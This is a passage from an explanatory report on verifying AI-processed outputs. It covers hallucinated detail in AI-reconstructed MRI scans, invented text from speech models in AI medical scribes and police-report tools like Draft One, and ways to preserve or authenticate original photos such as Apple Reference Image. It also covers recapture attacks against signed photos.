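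A cheaper option is to make one complete scan and have software discard part of the data before the network reconstructs the image. The reconstruction then lines up exactly with the image from the complete scan, which suits a patch-by-patch comparison. But this only simulates a faster scan, and it does not reproduce everything that changes in a real one, such as how much the patient moves or how the altered settings affect the contrast.

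Using an already accelerated scan as the reference is risky. *Reconstruction of shoulder MRI using deep learning and compressed sensing* (2023) used 2D reference scans accelerated 2.3 times and 3D ones accelerated eight times. The paper warns that a series of small losses can go unnoticed if each new method only has to match the previous one.

Readers should then count the lesions added and lost, without knowing which image is which, and the sample should include the small lesions that the hospital needs to find. Scores such as PSNR can catch gross faults but are not suited to finding added or lost lesions. The sample also has to be larger than in most of these studies. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of patients get a false lesion, a hospital would need to test about 300 patients and find no false lesions.

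### Reading a scan that has no reference

In everyday practice, the accelerated scan usually replaces the standard one, so the radiologist has nothing to compare it with. Haller and colleagues suggest checking whether a suspicious feature has a natural anatomical shape and whether it also appears in neighbouring slices and other types of image. Checking neighbouring slices is less reliable, since the false damage in the hip ran through eleven of them. A sequence that measures the same area separately gives better evidence, and Hakim and colleagues used one to rule out lesions in the temporal lobes.

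If a finding would lead to surgery or another serious step and the other images neither confirm it nor rule it out, the obvious choice is to repeat the sequence conventionally. In the hip case, the conventional sequence took about three minutes.

False absences are harder to handle because nothing in the image prompts a second look. The radiologist has to decide before the scan whether missing a small lesion would change the treatment. One more tiny metastasis may matter little in a patient who already has several large ones, but a great deal in a patient with no known metastases, and that is a good argument for giving the second patient a conventional scan from the start. When patients return regularly, radiologists who use the same method each time avoid mistaking a change of software for a change in the disease.

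The pasting test that Iagaru and colleagues tried with a cyst can also show that a clean image is inconclusive, but it takes too much work for routine use.

### What regulators ask of makers

According to Haller and colleagues, most AI-accelerated sequences fall into class II in the United States and class IIa in Europe, both moderate-risk categories. The maker of a class II device usually has to show the FDA that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. In Europe, an independent body reviews the maker's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark. Neither classification by itself sets a maximum rate of hallucinated detail.

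Conventional bench tests can miss errors in AI-reconstructed scans. Testers scan a phantom, an artificial object containing simple shapes such as discs and bars, and measure sharpness, noise and contrast. These tests were designed for conventional processing, and a network that reproduces a disc perfectly may still add a nonexistent fold to an image of a patient's bowel. Studies in which people read the scans come closer to clinical use, but each covers only the task its designers chose.

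The FDA researchers offer sFRC to developers as an additional bench test. They state that their paper does not represent FDA policy, so the paper does not make the test a requirement. They report that FDA authorisations for AI-based image reconstruction and processing software have grown by about 25% a year since 2018.

Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals, but Haller and colleagues note that makers publish few details of how their tools work, and that when a tool is part of the scanner, it may not be clear whether it was switched on. The radiologist may still be legally responsible for judging its output. Before buying such a tool, a hospital can at least ask the maker how many small lesions the tool added or removed in patients who also had a conventional scan, and at what acceleration.

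## Reviewing transcripts and reports written by a model from a recording

Anyone who doubts a transcript can play the recording, if someone kept it. This matters more and more because doctors and police officers now sign texts that software has drafted from audio. AI scribes draft clinical notes from the audio of consultations, and similar programs draft police reports from body-camera audio. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use AI for reports.

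These products typically use a speech model to turn the sound into a transcript and a language model to turn the transcript into a note or report. Either model can introduce an error, and a reader who sees only the finished text can't tell which one did.

### Words written over silence

The best-studied speech model is OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Calm-Whisper* (2025). One part of the model converts the sound into numbers, and another generates the text piece by piece, predicting each piece from both the sound and the text so far.

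When someone speaks clearly, the model chooses the next word mostly from the sound, but during a pause or a mumble it relies mostly on what people usually say next, much as a zoom model fills in a blurred shop sign. Once Whisper has written one invented word, that word influences the next, so the error can grow into a whole sentence or a repeating phrase.

Most readers would guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but a plausible extra sentence gives them no such clue.

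The standard accuracy score, the word error rate, can also hide invented words. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Ten invented words in a 2,000-word conversation raise it by only half a percentage point, whether they repeat "thank you" or add a confession. The score cannot be calculated for a recording with no speech, because that would mean dividing by zero.

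### The *Careless Whisper* study

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on nearly 40 hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and others were in a control group. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

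The researchers compared the two runs to find invented text. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the first transcript added a sentence about softened butter and the second added one about egg wash. Software picked out segments whose transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, and the researchers checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true share was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

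Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". In other transcripts, it made up names, family relationships or illnesses, or added thanks to the audience for watching.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background. Pauses probably explain part of the gap, since on average 41% of an aphasia segment contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, a difference of that size raises the odds of invented text by about 28%.

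A rate of 1.4% may sound low, but the segments averaged only ten seconds. If every ten seconds of a 15-minute consultation carried the same independent risk, about 72% of consultations would produce at least one invention. This may help explain the much higher figures that some users reported. In Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, a University of Michigan researcher describes finding inventions in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. (Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.)

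These results are now mainly of historical interest. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text in only 12, probably because OpenAI had updated it. They also ran the segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not show how often the other services failed on other recordings.

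### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly used recordings without speech, because any words in the transcript must then be invented, or "hallucinated". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives that study's hallucination rate for Whisper large-v3 as 40.3%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on a different set of recordings.

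Other speech models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that each of the other systems it tested invented text for at least a quarter of the files containing only noise. The paper's own system did much better, but its developers also chose the test files.

| System | Source | Non-speech recordings given invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues | 40.3% |
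| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues | 86.88% |
| Whisper large-v3 with correction | Aparin and colleagues | 27.33% |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Funasr-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 29.3% |
| Whisper-Aware LLM | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 4.5% |

The two results for Whisper large-v3 show how much the choice of recordings matters, so readers cannot use the table to rank systems from different papers. The figures also don't measure how often transcripts of real conversations contain invented text. They are more relevant to body-camera recordings, which may include long stretches of traffic or engine noise, than to recordings of brisk conversation in a quiet room.

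Some general audio models also report speech where there is none. *MECAT* (2025) gives several models' descriptions of two clips without speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one clip, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that this error is avoidable.

Developers can considerably reduce invented text. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal values, before it writes any text, can be used to identify recordings that are likely to make it invent some. They adjusted those values to get the corrected figure in the table, but this slightly lowered accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy.

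But a fix does not automatically reach products built on older versions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so its faults can spread to those models. A hospital or police department therefore needs to know which model and version its supplier uses.

### AI scribes and deleted audio

In October 2024 Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla's tool erased the original audio, for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so nobody could later compare the transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, said that errors can't be caught without the original to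 check against.

Nabla (2024) replied two days later in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. The company had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations to suppress invented text. Its software splits each draft note into individual facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and other information about the patient. Clinicians then review the note soon after the visit, while they still remember it. Nabla said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in nine million consultations.

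The fact check can catch errors that the language model adds when it writes the note. It is much less likely to catch errors already in the transcript, because a symptom invented in the transcript would appear to confirm the same symptom in the note. The lack of complaints is also limited evidence, since users can report only the errors they notice.

Nabla's better argument was about privacy. It said that clinicians had overwhelmingly advised against storing every consultation by default, and that they could keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. But a clinician has to decide before anyone knows the note will be disputed. Keeping the audio for a short, fixed period would give the clinician and patient time to find errors without creating a permanent archive of intimate conversations.

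*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found missing information in 18% of the rated drafts and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

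The doctors rated drafts of their own consultations from memory, usually within a day, so they may have missed errors in details they had forgotten. They had volunteered for the trial and may have been unusually enthusiastic about the tool.

Some reports give error rates per sentence, which look much lower than rates per note. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) cites a rate of about 1.5% for invented content across nearly 13,000 sentences. At that rate, an eight-sentence note would contain at least one invention about 11% of the time. A buyer comparing products should ask whether each supplier counts errors per sentence, per note or per patient.

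Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. The same tool made an error that is easier to miss when it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after the patient had talked about having had cancer.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

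Axon, a major supplier of police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes a report from a recording's transcript. It does not analyse the video, so it cannot describe anything that nobody mentioned aloud. It leaves bracketed gaps for the officer, who fills them in, edits the text and signs a statement that the report is accurate.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not save its original draft. Once an officer copied the edited text into the department's system and closed the window, the draft was gone. If the final report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the files whether the software or the officer had written it.

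EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said Draft One does not save the original draft "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas an officer and a company's software both contribute to a Draft One report. The distinction matters in court because a lawyer may want to question the officer about a particular sentence.

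Departments also struggled to find out which reports the software had helped write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 by searching for a disclosure it required in each one. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list of such reports. The prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any AI-assisted police narratives.

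A transcript can be accurate and still lead to a false report. According to Techdirt, an AI-written report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The software attributed the film's words to the wrong source. A more realistic programme, such as a crime drama, could have produced an error that nobody noticed.

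According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), US police departments can now keep the original draft and download it later, but the setting is off by default. The software saves the first draft but none of the officer's intermediate versions, so a reviewer can see what changed overall but not in what order. Administrators can also list Draft One use across the department.

According to the guide, officers can dictate or type extra information for the software to include, but the system does not store what they dictated or typed. If the department allows it, an officer can generate a draft from such notes without any recording. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its holders can by default read the transcripts and use Draft One but cannot play the recordings. A department that wants these officers to check drafts against the audio has to change that permission.

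### Laws on AI-written police reports

According to Kiowa County Press, Utah was the first US state to require police to disclose when AI has helped write a report, and California became the second in October 2025. California's law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*, compare AI laws in four states and single out SB 524 for its direct focus on police reports.

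*California SB 524*, reproduced by AGORA, requires police agencies to have a policy requiring each AI-assisted report to include the program's name and a prominent statement that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a log of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on.

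Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's statement. This protects the officer from having a machine's mistake treated as their own words, while letting a judge or defence lawyer see what the officer corrected.

SB 524 does not require agencies to save every edit. It requires the log to identify the recordings but does not itself require anyone to keep them. If other rules allow the agency to delete the audio before the AI draft, a reviewer could compare the report with the draft but not with what people said. The draft could also be deleted too early, because Draft One lets a department delete drafts together with the recordings. Axon warns against this if the department has to keep its reports for longer.

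### Checking the text against the recording

A reviewer should start with the audio, especially when checking for omissions, which were the most common error in the Davis trial. Reading a polished draft first makes it easy to accept its account of what mattered. Before opening the draft, a clinician or officer who was there can list the few points it must include. Someone who was not there can make the same kind of list after listening to the key part of the recording.

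The next step is to look for words in the transcript where the recording has no speech. Speech-detection software can mark the silent or noisy parts of the recording, and the reviewer can then play any of those parts where the transcript has words. This is easier if each sentence in the transcript has a time stamp. Barański and colleagues also compiled a list of the phrases Whisper most often makes up, which software can use to flag them. Such a list will not catch made-up text that fits the conversation, such as a false symptom.

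Many speech models can also give each word a confidence score, and a product should highlight passages with low scores. Passages with high scores still need checking, because a model may give a stock phrase a high score whether or not anyone said it. Differences between the transcript and one produced by another speech model can also point to errors. Running the same model again is less useful because it may repeat its mistakes.

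The reviewer should always play back the passages a decision depends on, including names, doses, numbers and words such as "not". Short answers need particular care. EFF points out that people often say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and that a report could present this as agreement or even a confession. The officer's video may help, because a nod or a gesture can change the meaning of a word.

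Checking only the suspicious passages would miss errors that look ordinary, so someone should also check a random sample of the other passages against the recording. The sample size should depend on how rare an error the organisation needs to detect.

The organisation has to keep the audio, the time-stamped transcript, the first draft and the signed text, and record which software version produced them, so that a later reviewer can repeat these checks. It should also log who made each change and when. Without that log, a supervisor who finds a false sentence in the final report that was not in the first draft may be unable to tell who added it.

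Careful checking takes time, which weakens the main argument for buying these tools. Techdirt describes a study of police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in which officers with Draft One filed their reports no faster than those without it, because they spent so long correcting the drafts. Most of them still believed it had saved time. A department that expects to save a lot of time may be assuming that its officers will do little checking.

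### Planted errors

It is still unclear how often the people who sign these texts catch the mistakes. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) argues that published research on AI scribes has mostly measured time and workload. Raka and colleagues found no study of whether trainee doctors notice errors in the notes they sign.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of whether the reviewer caught the errors in a draft. In the Davis trial, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged and changed 9% of the words in the median note. If serious errors had been equally common in the unchanged notes, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record with a serious error that no one had corrected. The real share may be lower, because doctors are presumably more likely to leave a draft alone if it is correct. But a doctor can rewrite half a note for style and still miss a wrong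 dose.

Draft One has two optional safeguards against careless signing. A department can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement without correcting anything. The department can also have the software insert obvious errors (one of Axon's examples is a spy network of "highly trained squirrels"), which the officer must remove before submitting the report.

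An officer who removes planted errors such as the squirrels has at least looked through the text. But the officer can spot them by skimming, without playing any of the recording, while finding a wrong street name or a missing "not" requires comparing the text with the sound. The software also blocks the report until the officer has removed every planted error, so no one can tell from a completed report how many the officer would have found unaided.

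A better test would use plausible errors, but planting them in real medical or police records would be risky because some might stay there. Raka and colleagues propose using simulated consultations instead. Trainees would correct notes containing planted inventions, omissions and misattributions, and teachers would record how many of each type the trainees found. The trainees would also estimate how well they had done, to compare their confidence with the result.

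*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) uses a similar set-up to test the software. Medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. The researchers then checked whether the mistakes appeared in the notes written by two AI scribes. A hospital could give such notes to its own doctors, with and without the audio, and count how many of the mistakes they find.

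## Keeping the unedited data

A hospital that has kept the audio can check a clinical note against what the patient said. To check a photograph the same way, a reviewer needs the picture from before the model changed it. Phones can preserve that picture in several ways, which differ in how much storage they need and how easily someone could fake the result.

### Raw files and second copies

The obvious way to keep the unedited data is to save the raw data with every photo, but this takes a lot of storage. If a 48-megapixel sensor uses 12 bits for each reading, one frame is 72 MB before compression, so someone who takes 50 photos a week would need about 187 GB a year. If the phone merges ten frames into each photo, a complete record would be ten times larger.

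The raw file may also be partly processed, as on Samsung's and Google's phones. Apple describes its ProRAW format as combining standard raw information with "advanced computational photography techniques".

A device can instead save an ordinary picture from before the riskiest step, as Google does when its zoom produces one image with generative AI and one without. Anyone can open the second image, and it takes no more storage than another photo. But nothing keeps the two files together. A witness will probably send the sharper one to the insurer, and may delete the other because it looks like a failed shot.

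Neither a raw file nor a second image proves where it came from. Someone who fakes a photograph can make a matching "original" by blurring the fake. This hardly matters unless the owner has a reason to lie, which may well be the case in a lawsuit.

Keeping the unedited picture can also put people at risk. If a photographer blurs a protester's face before publishing a photo, an earlier version stored in the same file would still identify the protester.

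### Marking the pixels a model may have invented

Punnappurath and colleagues propose an authentication mask that needs no second picture. The camera computes one yes-or-no value for each pixel at capture and stores the values in the photo's metadata.

Masud and colleagues built such a mask by comparing the picture before and after the generative step and flagging every pixel that changed by more than a threshold. If the threshold were 20 brightness levels, a pixel that went from 120 to 124 would count as authentic, and one that went from 120 to 190 would be flagged.

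Only the manufacturer can add a mask like this, and even the manufacturer may not know much about the model. Punnappurath and colleagues consider two cases. In one, camera engineers design and train the model themselves. In the other, engineers use somebody else's finished model and can see only its input and output. Masud and colleagues regard ready-made models as the more common and harder case.

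The threshold is a weak point because ordinary sharpening can change many pixels a great deal without affecting the picture's meaning, while the stroke that turns an R into an A may cover very few. Night photography is harder still, because brightening a dark scene changes nearly every pixel. Software that simply subtracted one version from the other would flag most of the photo, so a reviewer would learn little from it.

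### Recovering the earlier picture from the saved file

Masud and colleagues want the file to contain enough information to undo the generative step, because even a perfect mask cannot show what the camera captured before the model ran. Their method stores two very small neural networks in the photo.

1. When the user takes a photo, the camera briefly holds two versions of it, one from just before the generative step and one from just after.

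2. A small network called the encoder processes the later version and describes each pixel and its surroundings with 64 numbers. Engineers train the encoder in advance, with a separate one for each type of editing, such as zoom or low-light enhancement.

3. Another small network, the decoder, takes those 64 numbers and the pixel's position in the frame. From these it estimates how much the generative step changed the pixel's red, green and blue values.

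4. The camera then tunes the decoder to this particular photo. In each of 1,000 rounds it picks about 65,000 pixels at random, subtracts the estimated change from the finished picture, and adjusts the decoder so that the result comes closer to the earlier version.

5. The camera saves both networks in the metadata of the JPEG or HEIC file. It no longer needs the earlier version.

To see the earlier picture, a reviewer runs the networks on the saved photo and subtracts:

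recovered picture = saved picture − estimated change

This works without the phone or the model that made the change. The encoder takes up 127 KB and the decoder 53 KB, for a total of 180 KB. A manufacturer could store only the decoder with each photo and keep the encoders in an online archive, but the reviewer would then depend on the archive still existing.

Masud and colleagues measured accuracy as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). For ordinary pictures with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the formula is:

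PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical error)

The typical error is the root mean squared difference from the true earlier picture. Each extra 20 dB cuts this error to a tenth, and each extra 6 dB roughly halves it. The table converts the results into brightness levels and compares them with those of a 64 MB network that estimated the earlier picture from the finished one alone.

| Type of editing | Test pictures | With the stored networks | Typical error | Guessing without stored data | Typical error |
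|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged photographs (DIV2K) | 50 | 32.96 dB | 5.7 levels | 32.25 dB | 6.2 levels |
| Enlarged text (MARCONet) | 200 | 31.26 dB | 7.0 levels | 27.22 dB | 11.1 levels |
| Brightened dark photographs (LOL) | 50 | 36.34 dB | 3.9 levels | 23.04 dB | 18.0 levels |

For enlarged photographs, the stored networks were only slightly more accurate on average than guessing. They helped much more when many different originals would have led to the same finished picture. For example, the text model turned slightly and badly blurred versions of the same words into identical crisp lettering, so the result did not show how blurred the original had been. The figure for dark photographs looks the best, but an error of four levels matters more in those originals than in a picture taken in daylight. They were so dark that the researchers had to brighten them for display.

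The method also did better than storing the difference between the two versions as a compressed image. On 12-megapixel pictures, the stored networks reached an accuracy of 35.12 dB. A compressed difference of almost the same size reached only 27.44 dB, and one of 416 KB was still slightly less accurate, at 34.67 dB. The difference image also grows with the photo's resolution, while the networks stay the same size. Adding a mask and tuning the decoder only on the flagged pixels increased the metadata to 401 KB and reduced the accuracy to 30.28 dB.

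Some examples suggest that the method can recover meaning as well as brightness. In one dark photograph, enhancement made a QR code unreadable, and the method made it readable again. This is stronger evidence than visual resemblance because a scanner either reads a code or fails, although QR codes are designed to tolerate some damage. The method also changed "mall" back to "mail" and closely reproduced the plate that read GQB.

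But the paper's main results are in decibels rather than correctly recovered letters, and such averages can hide a wrong character.

The recovered picture is also an estimate. Masud and colleagues argue that the method does not risk adding fake content, because they trained it only to reduce pixel error, not to make pictures look realistic. That is a good reason to expect it to invent little new detail, but invented detail already in the finished picture may survive. The method subtracts the decoder's estimate of the change from the finished picture, so if the estimate is too small, part of the invented detail stays. This happened to rival methods in one of the paper's examples, where the recovered texture looked more like the invented version than the original.

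Several practical problems remain. Tuning the decoder took about three seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers did not test it on a phone. An encoder trained on all three types of editing was up to 1.5 dB less accurate than the specialised ones, so each new feature may need its own encoder. Because the networks are tuned to one exact picture, cropping or recompressing it would probably spoil the recovery. The method recovers only the picture from just before the generative step, so any earlier merging of frames or smoothing of texture would remain.

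For a reviewer, the most serious limit is that the metadata is unsecured. Masud and colleagues mention that encryption and hidden watermarks could protect it but leave both to others. Without protection, a forger could run the same tuning process with a false "earlier" picture and put the resulting networks in the file. The reviewer would then recover the forgery and might trust it more than an ordinary photo because it seemed to come from inside the camera.

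### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple has the sensor sign its own data so that others can detect tampering. A digital signature is a code that a device computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even one value in the file has changed.

Apple announced its system, Apple Reference Image, on 9 September 2026 and published a technical description six days later. Other cameras that sign photos usually sign them at the end of processing. According to Apple, this means an attacker could feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the phone's operating system and change the picture before the phone signs it.

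1. The owner turns on Reference Image in the camera settings and selects the mode in the camera app. The sensor restarts in a special state in which it signs the pixel values immediately after capture and its own firmware cannot change them. Each sensor generated its secret key on the production line and never releases it, Gregory explains.

2. A separate security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the limits of any digital zoom. A factory record links the chip to the sensor, so that Apple's servers can later check that both belong to the same phone.

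3. The phone adds two signed times instead of relying on its own clock, which the owner could change. It collects a time stamp from Apple about every 15 minutes, and the latest one proves that the photo is no older than that. It requests another just after the photo, which proves that the photo is no newer.

4. The phone saves all this as a digital negative, a signed file of sensor data from which Apple can later produce a faithful picture. The normal photo sits beside it. The owner can keep the negative on the phone indefinitely or pass it on as it is.

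5. If the owner decides to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that not even its own staff can see the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong together, and calculate a score for signs of fraud.

6. The servers then fill in the missing colours, adjust the tones and compress the result as a JPEG. This is about the least processing that makes sensor data viewable.

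7. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG. It combines two types of signature, RSA-3072 and ML-DSA-87, and the second is meant to withstand quantum computers, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026).

The owner has two pictures, the normal photo and a reference image, and can switch between them. If the normal photo shows a crisp letter A on a license plate and the reference image shows only a smear, the reviewer knows the phone added the letter. Comparing the two also reveals anything the owner later removed or added.

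The width of the time window depends on the phone's connection. If a phone collects a time stamp at 2.00 pm, takes a photo at 2.09 and gets the next stamp at 2.10, the photo provably dates from those ten minutes. But if a hiker loses the signal at 9 am and gets it back at 6 pm, the window is nine hours wide. Apple says that if its servers can't verify the earlier stamp at all, they use 31 March 2026, a date before the feature existed. The window is then several months wide, which will rarely settle a dispute.

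After processing a raw file into a JPEG, the phone moves the raw file to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the owner restores it. The JPEG is compressed, so it doesn't keep every sensor reading in the raw file. If somebody later found a fault in the processing software, the picture could be processed again only from the raw file. A lawyer or editor who expects a photo to be disputed should therefore ask the owner to save the raw file straight away.

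However, a photographer may have a good reason not to hand it over. Apple designed the finished reference images so that an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone. But Gregory describes the negative as specific to the device, so a photographer who gives a stranger several negatives may reveal that one person took them all.

### The fraud score and revocation

Unlike the signature checks, which pass or fail, the fraud score is a matter of degree. A neural network checks whether the readings have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. This gives some protection if an attacker gets false data signed, for example by extracting a key.

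Apple keeps the workings of this network secret. The network scores the picture without altering it, so the secrecy doesn't contradict Apple's promise that outsiders can check every transformation of the picture. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible, because forgers could use a published model to practise until their fakes passed. But it also means nobody outside Apple can tell how often the score misses a fake or casts doubt on a genuine photo.

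If Apple finds fraud, it can revoke one photo or every photo from a sensor without seeing the pictures. Gregory adds that the system keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of photos drifts far enough from what the sensor should physically produce, Apple can revoke them all.

A valid reference image can therefore become invalid later, so a newspaper that checks one before publication should check it again before relying on it in court. Revoking a whole sensor could also discredit genuine photos that its owner took before any fraud, so a revoked image is not necessarily fake. Apple no longer vouches for it, and the reviewer has to judge it like any other photograph.

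### Checking what Apple's servers do

Tsai (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max*, wondered why a photo has to leave the phone. Apple's answer is that an attacker who controlled the phone could interfere with any processing there, while the servers would stay secure. The servers also help protect the photographer. Apple's service signs every finished picture in the same way, so the signature does not reveal which phone took it.

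This means people have to trust the servers rather than the phone. Apple says experts can verify that the servers do not alter a negative during development, because "they can examine the software that does the work". Apple also records every version of that software in a public log that nobody can change without leaving a trace.

People can read the published software without knowing for certain that the servers run it. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Private Cloud Compute lacks a reproducible build, which would let outsiders compile the published source code and get exactly the program that is running. The post was criticising Apple's decision to run its most capable AI model on other companies' hardware in Google's cloud, so the objection would apply to Reference Image only if its developing software also lacked a reproducible build.

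Outsiders have studied part of the system. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software that connects iPhones to the servers and used it to send their own requests to Apple's AI model. Their work is evidence that researchers can examine the phone's side of the connection, but it did not test the Reference Image camera feature, which did not exist when they published in May 2026.

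As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published independent tests of Reference Image and no reports of a successful attack. The phones went on sale only on 18 September, so this is little evidence of how secure it is. Claims that it resists tampering rest on Apple's description and the judgement of people such as Gregory, who called it the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. Gregory has campaigned for such features for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

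### Photographing a screen

A forger can deceive a camera that signs its photos by displaying a fake picture on a good screen and photographing the screen. Every signature is valid because the sensor did record that light at that time. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers on Hacker News and Reddit raised this objection soon after Apple published the design.

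Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, call this a recapture attack and show how well it works. In one example, they removed a wallet from a photo, displayed the result on a television and photographed the screen. The new photo looked like an ordinary picture of a scene without a wallet.

They also tested whether people can tell a photo of a screen from a photo of a real scene. Each of 43 students sorted 16 photos on a laptop, eight of real scenes and eight of a high-quality television. The students were right 50.15% of the time (95% range about 46% to 54%), the same as guessing. They knew to look for photos of a screen, so an unsuspecting viewer would presumably do no better. A forensic examiner with the full-size file might do better, because screens can leave faint ripple patterns, but detectors that look for these patterns need training on the particular type of screen.

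Liu and colleagues propose using the depth sensor that many phones already have, which measures the distance to each part of the scene by timing reflected light. A separate model estimates how far away each part looks in the photo. If the photo shows a street stretching into the distance but the sensor measured a flat surface two metres away, the software highlights that area for the viewer.

They tried this on 122 scenes, including 78 recaptures from screens, projectors and printed cut-outs. The software detected 94.81% of the recaptures with an iPhone 14 Pro and 74.03% with a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus. The paper gives false-alarm rates of 0.02% for the iPhone and 17.78% for the Samsung. The 0.02% figure can't be right as a share of scenes, because one false alarm among the 44 ordinary scenes would be about 2%. On the photos from the student test, the same software wrongly flagged one real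 scene in eight.

The method also has gaps that matter to investigators. The depth sensors reached only about eight metres, so they could not confirm that a distant street was real. A realistic three-dimensional model could fool the software, and so could a digitally altered contract on a screen, because a real contract is flat too. Storing the depth data added 648 KB to each iPhone photo, several times the size of the networks that Masud and colleagues store.

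Gregory notes that Apple does not specify in its paper whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens, although specialised camera apps have done so for some time. The part of the analysis that Apple has described would not obviously catch them, because a photo of a screen has all the physical characteristics of any other photo from a genuine sensor.

No sensor can help much against a staged scene. A driver could add a second dent to a car with a hammer and take a valid reference image of it. The time stamps would prove when the driver took the photo, but not when or how the dent appeared.

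Apple guarantees only "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera", taken within a known period, which is less than some of its critics assume. A photo of a television fits that description. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that recapturing an image from a screen takes more effort than digital forgery. Software can produce thousands of fakes without human help, while each recapture requires someone to set up a screen and a camera. But a television and a phone mount are enough, so the extra effort will deter a casual prankster more than someone making a large fraudulent insurance claim.

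The attack also requires a photographer who intends to deceive. If the photographer is honest and the worry is that the phone changed a license plate or a face, a reference image is a good check because it shows what the sensor recorded before any generative model could alter it.

### Dependence on one company

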